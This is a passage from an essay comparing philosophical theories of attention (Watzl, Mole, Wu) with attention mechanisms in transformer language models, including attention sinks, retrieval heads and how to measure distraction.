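Watzl's theory makes priority a relation between mental states. In *Structures of the Mind*, on The Brains Blog, he compares the mind to a newspaper. The stories are thoughts, perceptions and feelings, and attention is the activity of arranging them, some on the front page and others further back. An item has priority only relative to other items in the same connected system.

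A transformer's weights don't provide such a ranking, because they don't show how to compare one head with another. Watzl also says that priority holds between states of the whole subject, not between parts of the underlying processing, although he expects the processing to mirror it. So some combination of weights might track priority, as one seems to in Morgan and colleagues' model. But Watzl's theory doesn't specify which combination, and he doubts that anyone can define priority in other terms. Researchers would have to find the right combination by experiment, and it might differ between models.

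Christopher Mole goes further and denies that any particular process is attention. According to his theory, cognitive unison, a person does a task attentively if none of the mental resources they could use for it are occupied with something that doesn't serve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to an orchestra playing in unison, which depends on what all the players are doing. *Attention is all they need* quotes a similar idea from the neuroscientist John Duncan, who wrote that attention develops "as different systems converge to work on related cognitive content".

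Applied to a transformer, this would make most heatmaps irrelevant. A head that puts nearly all its weight on an attention sink may be idle, but it isn't processing anything unrelated to the task, so a model could be in perfect unison with most of its attention weight on the first token. Another model might put large weights on the right passage while its feed-forward networks processed something else, and a heatmap wouldn't show that. The same head could also take part in attentive processing during one task but not another. Retrieval heads, for example, matter much more for copying a fact from a document than for recalling one from training.

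In a review of Mole's 2011 book *Attention is Cognitive Unison*, Watzl accepts that attention is not a localised process but objects that Mole's theory can't account for distraction. When a noise at the window draws someone's attention away from their work, they attend to the noise without doing anything attentively. Mole would call this a failure of attention.

The disagreement affects what should be measured. Suppose the list of locker codes includes an alarming but irrelevant sentence about a fire, the heads put more weight on it, and the model gets worse at reporting the codes. On Watzl's view, this could be a sign that the sentence gained priority, while on Mole's it would be a sign that the model's attention to the task had broken down. Wu would want to know whether the model used the sentence to guide a response. All three could accept every measurement and still disagree about what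 the model attended to. Watzl would need an index of the order of priority among items, Mole an index of how much processing served the task, and Wu an index of which items guided the answer.
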